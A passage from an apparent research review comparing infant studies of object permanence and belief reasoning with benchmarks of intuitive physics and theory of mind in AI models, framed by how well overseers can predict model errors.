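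ManyBabies therefore began with an easier question, whether viewers distinguish an agent who knows where something is from one who does not. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. In the animation, one character chases another through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each exit. The chased character hides in one box and then moves to the other. The chaser either sees all of this or is away until the move is over. While the chaser is out of sight in the tunnel, an eye-tracker or webcam records which exit the viewer watches.

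Adults favored the correct exit when the chaser knew the hiding place and had no such preference when it did not. Toddlers looked toward the hiding place in both conditions, and did so more when the chaser was ignorant, which nobody had predicted. Zimmer, a member of the team, thinks a flaw in the animation is a plausible cause, because other research has found that children of this age notice what people know. The study did not test false belief, so it neither supports nor undermines the 2005 result. But if toddlers cannot pass this easier test, researchers cannot use the method to show that they understand false beliefs.

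Both age groups did anticipate that the chaser would follow its target, which supports the expectation that agents pursue goals. However, a replication in several laboratories, published in 2020, found that infants anticipated an agent's path and not its goal. According to Zimmer, other studies found that viewers prioritized goals once they had enough information to learn what the agent wanted. The chase animation varied the starting points and hiding places so that viewers could not simply learn a path.

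### Expecting without acting

In a task Piaget devised, an adult hides a toy under cloth A several times, and each time the infant finds it. The adult then hides it under cloth B while the infant watches. Infants between about eight and twelve months often reach under A again. Psychologists call this the A-not-B error, and Piaget took it as evidence that infants do not yet think of an object as having a location of its own.

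In 1988 Baillargeon and Marcia Graber tested whether infants remember an object's location without requiring them to reach for it. Eight-month-olds watched an object disappear behind one of two screens. Fifteen seconds later a hand brought it out from behind either the correct screen or the other one, and infants looked longer when it came from the wrong one. A year later Baillargeon's group got the same result with a delay of 70 seconds, although infants of that age often reach for the wrong place after only a few seconds. They apparently remember where the object is but still reach for the place where they found it before.

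A widely accepted explanation for simpler search failures is that young infants can keep a hidden object in mind, and can carry out a two-step action to get a visible one, but cannot do both at once. The A-not-B task also requires them to hold back a reach that has just worked. Paulus objects that such explanations make the claim of early knowledge impossible to refute, because its defenders can blame any failure on the task's demands. The objection has some force, because the mismatch lasts well beyond infancy. In a 2000 study by Bruce Hood and colleagues, two-year-olds searched for a dropped ball underneath a solid shelf that must have stopped it. But experiments can test the defenders' explanation, because if extra demands are the problem, reducing them should improve the child's search.

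An AI agent could show the same split. A kitchen robot's model might correctly answer that the ladle is in the drawer, and the robot might then go to the shelf where it found the ladle on its last three attempts. Evaluators would miss this fault if they only questioned the model, and if they only watched the robot, they could not distinguish the fault from a failure to remember hidden objects.

### Innate or learned

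None of these experiments shows that the expectations are innate. A ten-week-old has already spent hundreds of hours watching things move behind other things. By Spelke's definition, an innate system must work on the infant's first informative encounters, so newborns are the crucial case. Stahl and Feigenson (2017) note in *Expectancy violations promote learning in young children* that some core knowledge appears in newborns. But Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph (2023) point out that the cortex has little control over eye, head and arm movements at birth and gains it slowly over the first year. If a newborn's looking depends mostly on evolutionarily older parts of the brain, it is weak evidence of adult-like thought.

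Researchers who favor innate principles also think infants learn a great deal. In Baillargeon's theory, infants are born with a basic framework and add rules about which details matter. By six and a half months, they know that a ball must be narrower than a container to fit inside it. They begin to notice the change when a green ball goes behind a narrow screen and a red one comes out at around eleven and a half months, though infants a month younger notice it if they have handled both balls first. Experience also helps infants understand agents. Three-month-olds normally see a mittened hand as reaching for a goal only after a session of picking up toys themselves while wearing sticky mittens.

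Both sides can accept these findings, so the question of where these expectations come from remains open. But whether a model lacks one of them doesn't depend on how humans come to have it.

### What a model's failure would show

For oversight, adults' expectations matter more than infants', because adults make the predictions. A model that fails a test can therefore surprise its overseer even if infants might also fail that test.

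| Standing of the infant evidence | Expectations | What one may conclude if a model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Well supported | Hidden objects persist; objects keep to connected paths and do not pass through each other; agents pursue goals efficiently | On this test, the model does not show an expectation that people use from infancy |
| Disputed | Agents act on what they have seen, and on false beliefs | The model differs from adults, but not necessarily from infants |
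| Weakly replicated | Infants prefer helpers; toddlers look ahead to where a mistaken person will search | The failure is no evidence of missing core knowledge |

Conclusions from the first group still depend on the test. Infants can have an expectation but fail to show it because events move too fast, too much in the scene is new, or they have watched too many similar trials. A model that has the expectation may also fail a test because of its format. *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents* reports that children aged four to six and adults stopped relying on solidity, continuity and contact after seeing a few on-screen events that violated these principles. A model may similarly accept a ball passing through a wall because the video is a cartoon, so a tester should repeat the event in realistic video before concluding that the model lacks the expectation.

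False belief shows why the second group still matters to overseers. Psychologists long thought that children learn to understand false beliefs at around four, and adults undoubtedly use this understanding. If a robot cannot work out that Anna will look in the drawer, Ben will probably misjudge what it does when she comes in from the garden, regardless of what 15-month-olds understand. The third group is different because the adult equivalents are tastes or habits of looking. A model that shows no preference for helpers gives about the same result as the 567 infants in the hill experiment.

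Margoni and colleagues stress that looking times can show whether infants hold an expectation, but not how firmly they hold it. If one gap in looking time is twice as large as another, it does not follow that the infants were twice as surprised. A tester can therefore check whether a model reacts more to an impossible event than to a possible one, but cannot use the size of the reaction to conclude that the model has a six-month-old's grasp of physics.

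## Tests of intuitive physics in AI models

Researchers measure surprise in video prediction models, question multimodal models, and check whether AI-generated videos obey physics. They have mostly run tests that isolate a single expectation on models from 2025 or earlier, and have given models from late 2026 broader tests of everyday judgment.

### Surprise in video prediction models

Suppose a tester has two matching videos of a ball rolling toward a wall. In one the ball stops at the wall, and in the other it rolls through. V-JEPA, a family of video prediction models from Meta, does not draw a picture of what should come next, so the tester has to compare numbers. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, describe a procedure with these steps:

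1. The tester cuts each video into overlapping windows of 16 frames. The first frames in a window are the context, and the rest are the target.
2. One part of the model, the encoder, divides the context frames into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers that summarizes it.
3. Another part, the predictor, uses the context to calculate what the lists for the target frames should be.
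4. The encoder processes the real target frames, which gives the actual lists.
5. The tester takes the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual numbers, then averages over all windows. The result is the video's prediction error, E.

The surprise score for the pair is S = E(impossible) − E(possible), where E is the average error for a video. Suppose the predicted list for a patch is (0.3, 0.5) and the actual list is (0.2, 0.9). The differences are 0.1 and 0.4, so the error for that patch is their mean, 0.25. If the average error is 0.31 for the video where the ball stops and 0.36 for the one where it rolls through, S is 0.05. Any positive score counts as a correct answer, so a model that responded at random would be right on half of the pairs.

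The subtraction matters because some videos are harder to predict than others. A busy street produces more error than a ball on an empty table, even though nothing impossible happens in the street. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, found that a fixed error threshold wrongly flags many possible events as impossible. In some of their rendered scenes, the impossible event had a lower error than the possible one. A robot at work sees each event only once, so it has no matching video whose error it could subtract. Good scores on paired videos therefore do not mean that a robot's prediction error could alert its overseer to something odd.

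The original IntPhys test used pairs of simple computer-generated scenes, and by 2025 the best V-JEPA model was getting 98 percent of them right. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version with 1,416 videos. Its scenes look realistic, with shadows and cluttered backgrounds. The critical event is always out of view, often for longer than in earlier tests, and in many videos this is because the camera turns away and back. The videos cover permanence, continuity, solidity and immutability (the expectation that an object keeps its shape and structure).

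Both versions group their videos in fours to block shortcuts. In one group, a silver ball rolls down a path that may have a brick on it. The ball either changes direction, which is possible only if the brick is there, or carries straight on, which is possible only if it isn't. Each motion appears once as a possible event and once as an impossible one. A model that produced more error whenever the ball turned suddenly would get the pair without the brick right and the pair with the brick wrong, for a score of 50 percent.

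| Model | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-4B, a video generator | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2, which fills in missing pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a multimodal model | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | — | 96.4% |

The comparison favored the models. People rated one video at a time, after watching ten physically possible ones to get used to the style, and the human score is a majority vote among three raters. The video prediction models were scored on pairs and only had to produce more error for the impossible video than for the possible one. When they were scored on single videos, as people were, their scores fell even closer to chance. Bordes and colleagues also tried most models with about a dozen settings and reported the best run.

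V-JEPA's drop from 98 to 54 percent has at least two explanations. The model may have learned something specific to the simple scenes rather than a general expectation about objects. Or it may have the expectation but lose track of the object before using it, since it processes only a few frames at a time and IntPhys 2 hides things for longer. Bordes and colleagues point to memory as a notable factor. The same ambiguity arises with infants, who can remember a toy's location and still reach for the wrong place. The two explanations would lead the kitchen robot's overseer to expect different behavior. A robot with a short memory would find a ladle that someone had just put in the drawer but not one put away a minute earlier.

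Later work on V-JEPA has produced mixed results. In November 2026, Xu and Cai tested four versions on older, simpler videos. All four scored below 50 percent on whether a moving object keeps its direction, although Spelke's 1994 list of infant principles also leaves out inertia. Xu and Cai also found that the result for a pair of videos can reverse if only the errors at the place and time of the violation are counted.

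An unusual method has come close to the human score on IntPhys 2. In *GEOPHYS*, Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) used four image encoders, which turn single pictures into lists of numbers and were not trained on video. They ran every frame of a video through an encoder and measured how smoothly the numbers changed, on the theory that impossible events cause abrupt changes. Each encoder alone identified the impossible video in 59 to 62 percent of pairs. Using the most confident encoder's answer raised this to 93.3 percent.

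That is a surprisingly large gain. If the encoders made their mistakes independently, at least one would be right on about 97 percent of pairs, so the most confident encoder must nearly always have been right. It is also unclear what cue the encoders picked up, because grouping the videos in fours should cancel out a simple preference for smooth motion. Internò and colleagues do not claim that the encoders represent physics, and they note that their measure gives a video the same score whether it is played forward or backward. The method may work well for screening videos, but its results are not evidence that any of these models has learned that objects persist.

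### Questions put to multimodal models

A model that answers in words can fail for more reasons than one that predicts video, because it has to see the event, judge it and report the judgment. In 2024, Jassim, Holubar and colleagues published *GRASP*, a test designed to separate errors in seeing from errors in judging. Its first level has simple questions about what a video shows, such as the color of a ball or the direction it rolls. The second level has 16 physics tests, many adapted from infant experiments. Each test has 128 videos of possible events and 128 of impossible ones, and the model answers yes or no to a question such as whether the ball's path is plausible.

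The models of that time scored 50 percent or less on the physics tests, while people averaged about 80 percent. One test lowered the human average because people could not tell that a ball had bounced at the wrong angle. The models also failed much of the first level, so their physics scores mean little. When Jassim and colleagues described the events in writing, GPT-4 judged 75 percent of them correctly.

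*Pixels to Principles* (Ballout, Jassim and Bruni, 2025) repeated the test with newer models that could handle the first level. Alibaba's largest Qwen 2.5 VL model averaged 99.7 percent on that level with the best method of reading its answers. But no model scored above 54 percent on the physics tests overall, or above about 52 percent on IntPhys 2. When asked to describe a video of an orange ball rolling up a plank without slowing down, the largest open models all missed key details or made things up. Results on single tests varied widely, though, and InternVL 2.5 reached 97.7 percent on one test of gravity and support.

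To find out where the models went wrong, Ballout and colleagues trained small classifiers to sort videos into possible and impossible using the models' internal activity. On GRASP, classifiers that used activity from the vision part of a model could often do this, even though the model's own answers were close to chance. The vision part had captured information that the language part made little use of. On IntPhys 2, the classifiers failed at every stage, so the models apparently contained no usable information. A successful classifier may have found some other difference between the two sets of videos, so it does not prove that a model has expectations about physical events. But it does show that a wrong answer is weak evidence about what information the rest of the model contains.

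*Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2025) used experiments from adult psychology to test five models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus. One task was to judge from photographs whether real towers of wooden blocks were stable. People were right only 65.6 percent of the time, and GPT-4V did slightly better than chance. In a task based on the game Jenga, GPT-4V came close to people at estimating how many blocks would fall if someone removed a particular one. But when it had to judge whether a ball would have gone through a gate if another ball had not hit it, GPT-4V gave the maximum rating of 100 every time.

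An overseer who misjudges a third of all block towers would be surprised more often by a robot with perfect judgment than by one that makes the same mistakes, so human accuracy is not always the right target. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues therefore also measured whether the models' answers followed people's. GPT-4V was the only model whose judgments of the towers were related to human ones, and the relationship was much weaker than that between one person's judgments and the group average.

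### Basic and advanced abilities

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison of whole abilities in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*. Their test, CoreCognition, has 1,503 questions on 12 concepts, from object permanence to tool use. They gave it to 230 models with 11 different prompts. In one object permanence scenario, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and shuffles the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is. Li and colleagues presented every question several times with the options in a different order, so that models couldn't gain by always picking the first option.

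The table shows some of the results for people, OpenAI's o1 and two Alibaba models. Among the leading models that Li and colleagues list, o1 had the highest average.

| Ability | People | o1 | QVQ-72B | Qwen-VL-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that hidden objects persist | 88.1% | 57.0% | 53.2% | 42.0% |
| Judging how objects interact | 91.5% | 75.5% | 59.1% | 57.9% |
| Working out what others see | 92.0% | 55.2% | 83.3% | 27.9% |
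| Working out what others want | 82.0% | 87.5% | 30.7% | 81.0% |
| Using tools | 91.9% | 98.2% | 94.8% | 98.0% |
| Average for all 12 abilities | 87.0% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 67.9% |

The two Alibaba models, Qwen-VL-Max and QVQ-72B, have almost the same average but nearly opposite results on the two psychology abilities. Qwen-VL-Max is good at working out what people want and poor at working out what they see. An overseer who relied on experience with Qwen-VL-Max to predict QVQ-72B's results on these abilities would be badly wrong, and could not tell this from the averages.

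Li and colleagues sorted the 12 abilities into early, middle and late stages of childhood, following Piaget, and compared models of different sizes. Scores on the late abilities rose with model size, but scores on seven of the nine early and middle abilities rose significantly less. Larger models did worse at working out what others see. Models that reason at length before answering had no clear advantage over similar models that do not.

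The contrast between basic and advanced abilities depends partly on this sorting. Li and colleagues put understanding what others want in the last stage, but infants of six to nine months already seem to expect a reaching hand to have a goal. In Spelke's scheme, understanding what others want would be one of the most basic abilities on the list, and o1 scored higher on it than people did. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that these models were weak on hidden objects and on other people's viewpoints, and that larger models did little better.

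Li and colleagues also checked whether correct answers came from shortcuts, using a control they call concept hacking. They changed the pictures for 45 questions so that each question had the opposite answer. For example, if the original photograph shows a bridge that only seems to get narrower with distance, the altered one could show a bridge that really does. A model that knows the concept should get both right, but one that has merely learned that bridges in photographs keep their width will get only the original right.

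Most models did better than chance on both versions but worse than people, and almost none did equally well on the two. Some of the largest and strongest, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals but worse than chance on the altered pictures. Larger models were not reliably less likely to show this pattern. The 45 pairs cover 12 concepts, an average of fewer than four pairs each, which is too few to tell which expectations a model only appeared to have.

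Another result suggests that the models failed to apply some of what they had learned. Adding a short description of the concept being tested to the prompt raised accuracy by more than 6 percent, a bigger gain than any other prompt produced. An overseer who sends a robot to fetch a ladle from a drawer is unlikely to include a description of object permanence in the instructions.

### Generated video

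Video generators give a more direct view of a model's predictions, because anyone can watch the result. In *PhysicsMind*, Mak, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave seven of them the first frame of a scene and a description of the setup. When the scene was a loaded lever, OpenAI's Sora 2 ended with the lever in the correct position 40 percent of the time and Google's Veo 3.1 35 percent. The best generator reached 48 percent, slightly worse than guessing. Sora 2 did sometimes get inertia right, as when someone whips a sheet of paper out from under an object and the object stays put.

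Internò and colleagues report similar weaknesses on other tests. One checks whether a video generator assigns a higher probability to a possible video than to a matching impossible one. Twelve generators did so only 39 to 56 percent of the time. Results improve when a system makes many attempts. On a test that compares generated clips with real footage, the generator MAGI-1's score rose from 50.0 to 64.5 when the image-encoder method chose the best of 16 clips. These weaknesses could directly affect a robot that plans by generating video of what might happen next. They are weaker evidence about an agent that plans in words, which may still correctly predict which way a lever tips.

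### What newer models get wrong

Models released in 2026 seem to know the laws of physics much better than they can interpret a scene. *TriPhysBench* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 410 questions about 200 videos. To answer them, a model has to measure something, look something up and calculate. For instance, to find the energy of a mechanic's moving hand, it must estimate the speed of the wrist from the video and look up a typical mass for a hand. The models could search the web and run code. In November 2026 Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best average answer score, 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.44.

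Sun and colleagues also had another AI model grade the models' working. On questions about people's measured movements, GPT-5.5 scored 0.93 for choosing a suitable formula but only 0.42 for identifying the quantities to put into it, and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.90 and 0.49. The overall score of 0.50 does not show a lack of common sense, since few adults could estimate the energy of a moving hand either.

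Mak and colleagues found similar results in January 2026 when they tested multimodal models with multiple-choice questions about filmed and simulated scenes, covering three topics from a high school textbook. GPT-5 was right 70 percent of the time about how objects balance and 76 percent of the time about levers, and OpenAI's o4-mini reached 85 percent on inertia. Most scores differ by multiples of about five points, which suggests that each category had only around 20 questions, so small differences mean little. Many mistakes came from misreading labels. Some models also compared two weights without checking that both were on the lever. This looks like a failure of the contact principle, though it could just as easily be carelessness.

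Mak and colleagues also found that GPT-5 and several other commercial models did worse on simulated scenes than on real ones. In tests of balance, GPT-5 scored 70 percent on real scenes but 35 percent on matching simulated ones. *GRASP* and IntPhys 2 consist entirely of simulated videos, so they may understate how well some models would do in a real kitchen.

The broadest recent test, from *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), has 522 questions about real photographs and videos. People can answer them almost at a glance, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars or why someone has stopped running after a bus. Guo and colleagues wanted to test what people infer from a picture. They distinguish this from seeing what is in it, which BabyVision, another 2026 benchmark, tests with basic visual tasks that young children find easy. Models answer in their own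 words, and an answer counts only if it meets every requirement on a checklist.

On Guo and colleagues' test in October 2026, people scored 93.1 percent and the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.6 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 41.6 percent. GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6 percent without the pictures, so the text alone reveals little about the answers. People scored high partly because Guo and colleagues discarded 85 percent of the draft questions, including those on which reviewers disagreed. The test therefore fits this report's question fairly well, because a model's mistake is most likely to surprise an overseer when the answer seems obvious to everyone.

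The gap has been closing quickly. GPT-6 Sol scored 31.2 percent and its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 46.6 percent. Newer models have come out since October.

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. In 53 percent, the model had misread something visible, such as an object's size, which way it faced, or whether it was behind or beside another object. In 41 percent, it had failed to infer something the picture did not show, often because it missed a decisive clue. Only 5 percent came from faulty logic. Among questions about hidden things, the most common mistake was miscounting the objects out of sight, such as boxes concealed by others in a stack. This is the closest the test comes to measuring object permanence. GPT-6 Astra answered 60 percent of the questions about hidden things correctly.

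Experience with one model's mistakes should help an overseer anticipate another's to some extent, because when five or more models failed the same question, typically 80 percent of them failed for the same reason. But the overall ranking is a poor guide to a model's specific weaknesses, including ones that would matter for a robot arm. The top-ranked model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 22 percent at its highest setting on judging whether something is within reach, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 percent.

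The harness, the software a model runs in, also makes a large difference. Guo and colleagues ran some of the models in harnesses that let them inspect a picture repeatedly, for example by zooming in. On 388 of the questions, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8 to 51.3 percent, with a typical run taking 72 steps. GPT-6 Astra reached 59.3 percent, the highest score of any combination of model and harness. Closer inspection helped models find missed clues and identify objects, but it did not help them judge depth. Across all the combinations, mistakes about whether objects that overlap in a picture are actually lined up in space went from 102 to 101. Zooming in on a flat picture does not show how far away anything is, though a robot can move its camera and look from the side.

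These 2026 tests show a large gap in everyday physical judgment, much of which comes from misreading what is in view. None of them repeats the strict comparison of possible and impossible events with the latest multimodal models, so they cannot settle whether GPT-6 Astra would predict that a ladle stays in a closed drawer. A robot that misjudges the distance to the drawer may surprise an overseer as much as one that loses track of what is inside, but a better camera might fix only the first problem.

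The table gives the best result for each expectation, excluding the combined image encoders. The figures from Bordes and colleagues come from small sets of videos with a moving camera, where the top scores were highest.

| Expectation | Source and date | Best model | People | Does a gap remain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects persist (questions) | Li and colleagues, 2025 | InternVL3-78B, 74.1% | 88.1% | Yes, for models up to early 2025 |
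| Hidden objects persist (realistic video) | Bordes and colleagues, 2025 | V-JEPA, 67.7% | 99.3% | Yes, for 2025 models |
| Objects keep their shape | Bordes and colleagues, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 64.0% | 90.4% | Yes, for 2025 models |
| Objects follow connected paths | Bordes and colleagues, 2025 | V-JEPA 2, 75.0% | 94.4% | Yes, for 2025 models |
| Objects do not pass through each other | Bordes and colleagues, 2025 | VideoMAEv2, 59.6% | 95.2% | Yes, for 2025 models |
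| Objects need support | Ballout and colleagues, July 2025 | InternVL 2.5, 97.7% on one test | About 80% across all of *GRASP* | Not on that test |
| Objects balance around their center of mass | Mak and colleagues, January 2026 | GPT-5, 70% | — | Unclear |
| Objects keep moving or stay at rest | Mak and colleagues, January 2026 | o4-mini, 85% | — | Unclear |
| Everyday physical and spatial judgment | Guo and colleagues, October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 53.6% | 94.9% | Yes, a large one |

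## Tests of intuitive psychology in AI models

A robot that understands how drawers work could still misjudge where a person will look for her keys, because that depends on where she thinks they are. To test whether models can work out what people want and believe, researchers use animations based on infant experiments, written stories about people who lack some piece of information, and, more recently, tasks in which a model has to act on what others know.

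### Animations based on infant experiments

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, turned several infant experiments into short animations in which a simple shape, the agent, moves around a grid seen from above. One task copies Woodward's experiment with the reaching hand. In eight clips, the agent goes to the same one of two objects. After the objects swap places, a model should expect the agent to go to the same object as before rather than follow its old path to the other one. Scoring works as it does for paired physics videos, so guessing gives 50 percent.

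Gandhi and colleagues trained three small neural networks on more than 20,000 practice episodes. On the task with swapped objects, two scored about 48 percent. The third scored 26 percent, well below chance, because it had learned that the agent preferred a place rather than an object.

All three networks scored above 99 percent on a task where the agent took either a short route or a needlessly long one. But they seem to have simply expected every agent to head straight for an object. In another task, a locked barrier could surround the object, and the agent then had to fetch a key to unlock it. The networks scored about 99 percent when the barrier was gone and the agent should go straight to the object, but only between 47 and 63 percent when the agent needed the key.

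Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed the animations to 11-month-olds over video calls. The infants looked longer when the agent went to the other object and when it took an inefficient path. Both effects appeared again in a second experiment, though the effect for the other object only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Infants showed no clear expectation about whether a new agent would share the first one's preference. The networks were also at chance on that task, so it does not distinguish them from infants. The clearest difference came when the objects were swapped, because infants expected the agent to keep the same goal and the networks did not.

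Later models did better. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions*, Hein and Diepold found that a newer type of video network matched infants more closely, though their error analysis still found problems. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) instead used a model that starts from explicit assumptions about agents and updates its beliefs about each one with new observations.

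A second set of animations came out in the same year as the first. Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, used three-dimensional scenes with walls, ramps, bridges and gaps, in four scenarios:

- An agent that prefers one object should still go for it when the objects have moved.
- An agent should take the most efficient route that the obstacles allow.
- If an agent jumps while a screen hides part of its path, there should be something behind the screen that it had to jump over.
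- An agent that overcame a bigger obstacle to reach one object than it would for another should choose the first when it can have either.

These scenarios test intuitive psychology and intuitive physics together, because judging whether a jump is efficient requires knowing that walls are solid. In one version the agent goes straight through a wall, which identifies models that expect the shortest path and ignore the obstacle.

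Shu and colleagues compared models with adults, who on average rated the videos meant to be surprising as more surprising than the others. A neural network that had learned about agents from examples did reasonably well on similar scenes but worse when the obstacles or the scenario changed. A model with built-in knowledge of planning, objects and physics handled these changes better. Shu and colleagues argue that shared expectations can serve as "common ground to promote mutual understanding" between people and machines. However, their benchmark tests only whether a machine can predict agents, not whether people can predict the machine's behavior.

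The models in these comparisons were small, specialized networks, so their failures are weak evidence about the large language models that run today's agents. Researchers have mostly given those language models written tests.

### Written false-belief tests

In one classic test, someone finds a bag full of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". The finder has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it. The model has to say what the finder thinks is in the bag after reading the label. The correct answer is chocolate, but a model that considered only the bag's actual contents would say popcorn.

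Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review the debate over false-belief tests. Michal Kosinski had a research assistant write 40 new tests, so that models could not have memorized them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made small changes to such tests that removed the false belief. In one test, for example, someone finds a mislabeled bag of popcorn, and Ullman made the bag transparent so that the finder could see what was inside. In many of Ullman's examples, GPT-3.5 passed the original test and failed the altered one.

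Ullman concluded that these models probably had no theory of mind, but a later study by Pi and colleagues suggests another cause for their errors. Many of the errors disappeared when the story stated that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag. The models may therefore have been able to reason about beliefs but failed to work out who could see what. Either fault would lead a robot to tell someone about popcorn they can already see.

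Newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they now handle most of Ullman's changes correctly. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (January 2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn tested four of these reasoning models: GPT-5, a Claude model, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. They wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes, in case the originals were in the training data. In one story, a see-through shoebox contains toys but has a shoe brand on the label. Three of the models got full marks on it, and Grok-3-mini made one partial error.

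Reasoning seems to help Claude with the altered stories. Across all of them, it scored 10 of 14 points with reasoning on and 7 with it off. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box, writes the name of a shoe brand on it and then reads his own label. With reasoning off, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box contained shoes, then corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

No model fully passed two of the stories. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. De Haan and colleagues say Adu will look for the flower on the suitcase because he will see it there as soon as he comes back into the room. Every model chose the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models cannot picture the scene. But according to the story, Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, and many people might take the question to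 be about where he expects the flower to be. These failures are weak evidence because there are no human answers to compare them with.

De Haan and colleagues reproduce more worrying scores from an earlier test that mixes false beliefs with true ones, where the character did see the object move. On its lowest reasoning setting, OpenAI's o3-mini correctly answered 62.5 percent of the false-belief questions and 65.5 percent of the true-belief ones. On its highest setting, it scored 99.5 percent on false beliefs but only 28.5 percent on true ones, so its average stayed at 64 percent. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 100 and 36 percent. These models, now old, were apparently too quick to assume that people were mistaken. A robot with the same fault would tell Anna about keys she had just watched Ben move, which is harmless, but it might also ignore a correct warning from her because it assumed her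 information was out of date.

A model might also succeed by learning which words tend to occur together. Trott, Taylor and colleagues examined this possibility in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (February 2026), using 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download. In each of 192 short passages, someone moves an object, such as a book, from one place to another while its owner is either watching or away. The last sentence breaks off just before the location, as in "John looks for the book in the ...", and the researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two places. Each passage mentions both places twice, in varying order, so a model cannot do well just by choosing the one mentioned last.

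Only 14 of the 41 models reliably responded to whether the owner had seen the move. The best were right 74.5 percent of the time and the average was 56.4 percent, compared with 82.7 percent for people. Trott and colleagues then tested whether word statistics could explain the human answers. No model's probabilities fully accounted for the difference between people's answers when the owner was watching and when the owner was away, as they should have if word statistics were the whole explanation.

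Both people and models were more inclined to attribute a false belief when the sentence said that John "thinks" the book is somewhere than when it said where he "looks". This effect was smaller, and its size in people was within the range found in the models, so word statistics may fully explain it.

The study also measured how closely the models' answers followed people's from passage to passage. The model that matched people best explained 26 percent of the variation in their answers, so someone who assumed it would answer like a person would often be wrong. But accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size, and most of the models were small and old by 2026 standards, so the largest commercial models may follow people more closely.

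### Stating a belief and using it

A model can correctly say what someone believes and still fail to use that information. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to answer whether Mary knows about the mold, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable. Guessing would score 50 percent on each question. Gu and colleagues later added newer models, including GPT-5.

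| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether the action was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5 almost always recognized that people like Mary did not know about the problem, but in about a third of the stories it predicted that they would act as if they knew. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden in it, and a neighbor sees her pass. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbor would keep away and call animal control. When asked to think step by step, it discussed the danger at length and gave the same answer, without considering that the neighbor could not see the snake.

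The first and last columns need some caution. The person in the story never knows about the problem, and the action is always reasonable given what the person knows, so a model that tended to answer "no" to everything would score very well on the first question and very badly on the last. The middle column is better evidence of a gap because the model has to choose between two specific actions.

The models often had the information they needed. When Gu and colleagues added a model's own answer to the first question to the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at predicting what the person would do rose from 67 to 97 percent, and GPT-4o's rose from 50 to 83 percent. Telling the models to think step by step helped less.

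### Tests in which the model has to act

*SimpleToM* tests whether models can use a belief by having them answer questions about it. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) instead has models control agents, usually three, in a simulated house. Each agent has private information, cannot enter some rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent may know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only another can reach that cabinet. The team succeeds if everything ends up in the right place. Afterwards, the researchers ask each agent about another's knowledge, such as whether a teammate thinks the fridge is open.

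Juneja and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could complete when every agent had all the information, so poor navigation should not explain the failures. They tested seven models on a standard set and a hard set, with three attempts at each task. The table shows average success per attempt for the four models whose runs were complete.

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Standard belief questions correct | Hard tasks completed | Hard belief questions correct |
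|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |

On the hard set, the models were far better at answering than at acting, and none completed any task on all three attempts. But on the standard set, GPT-5.4 did equally well at both, and the two Gemini models were better at acting.

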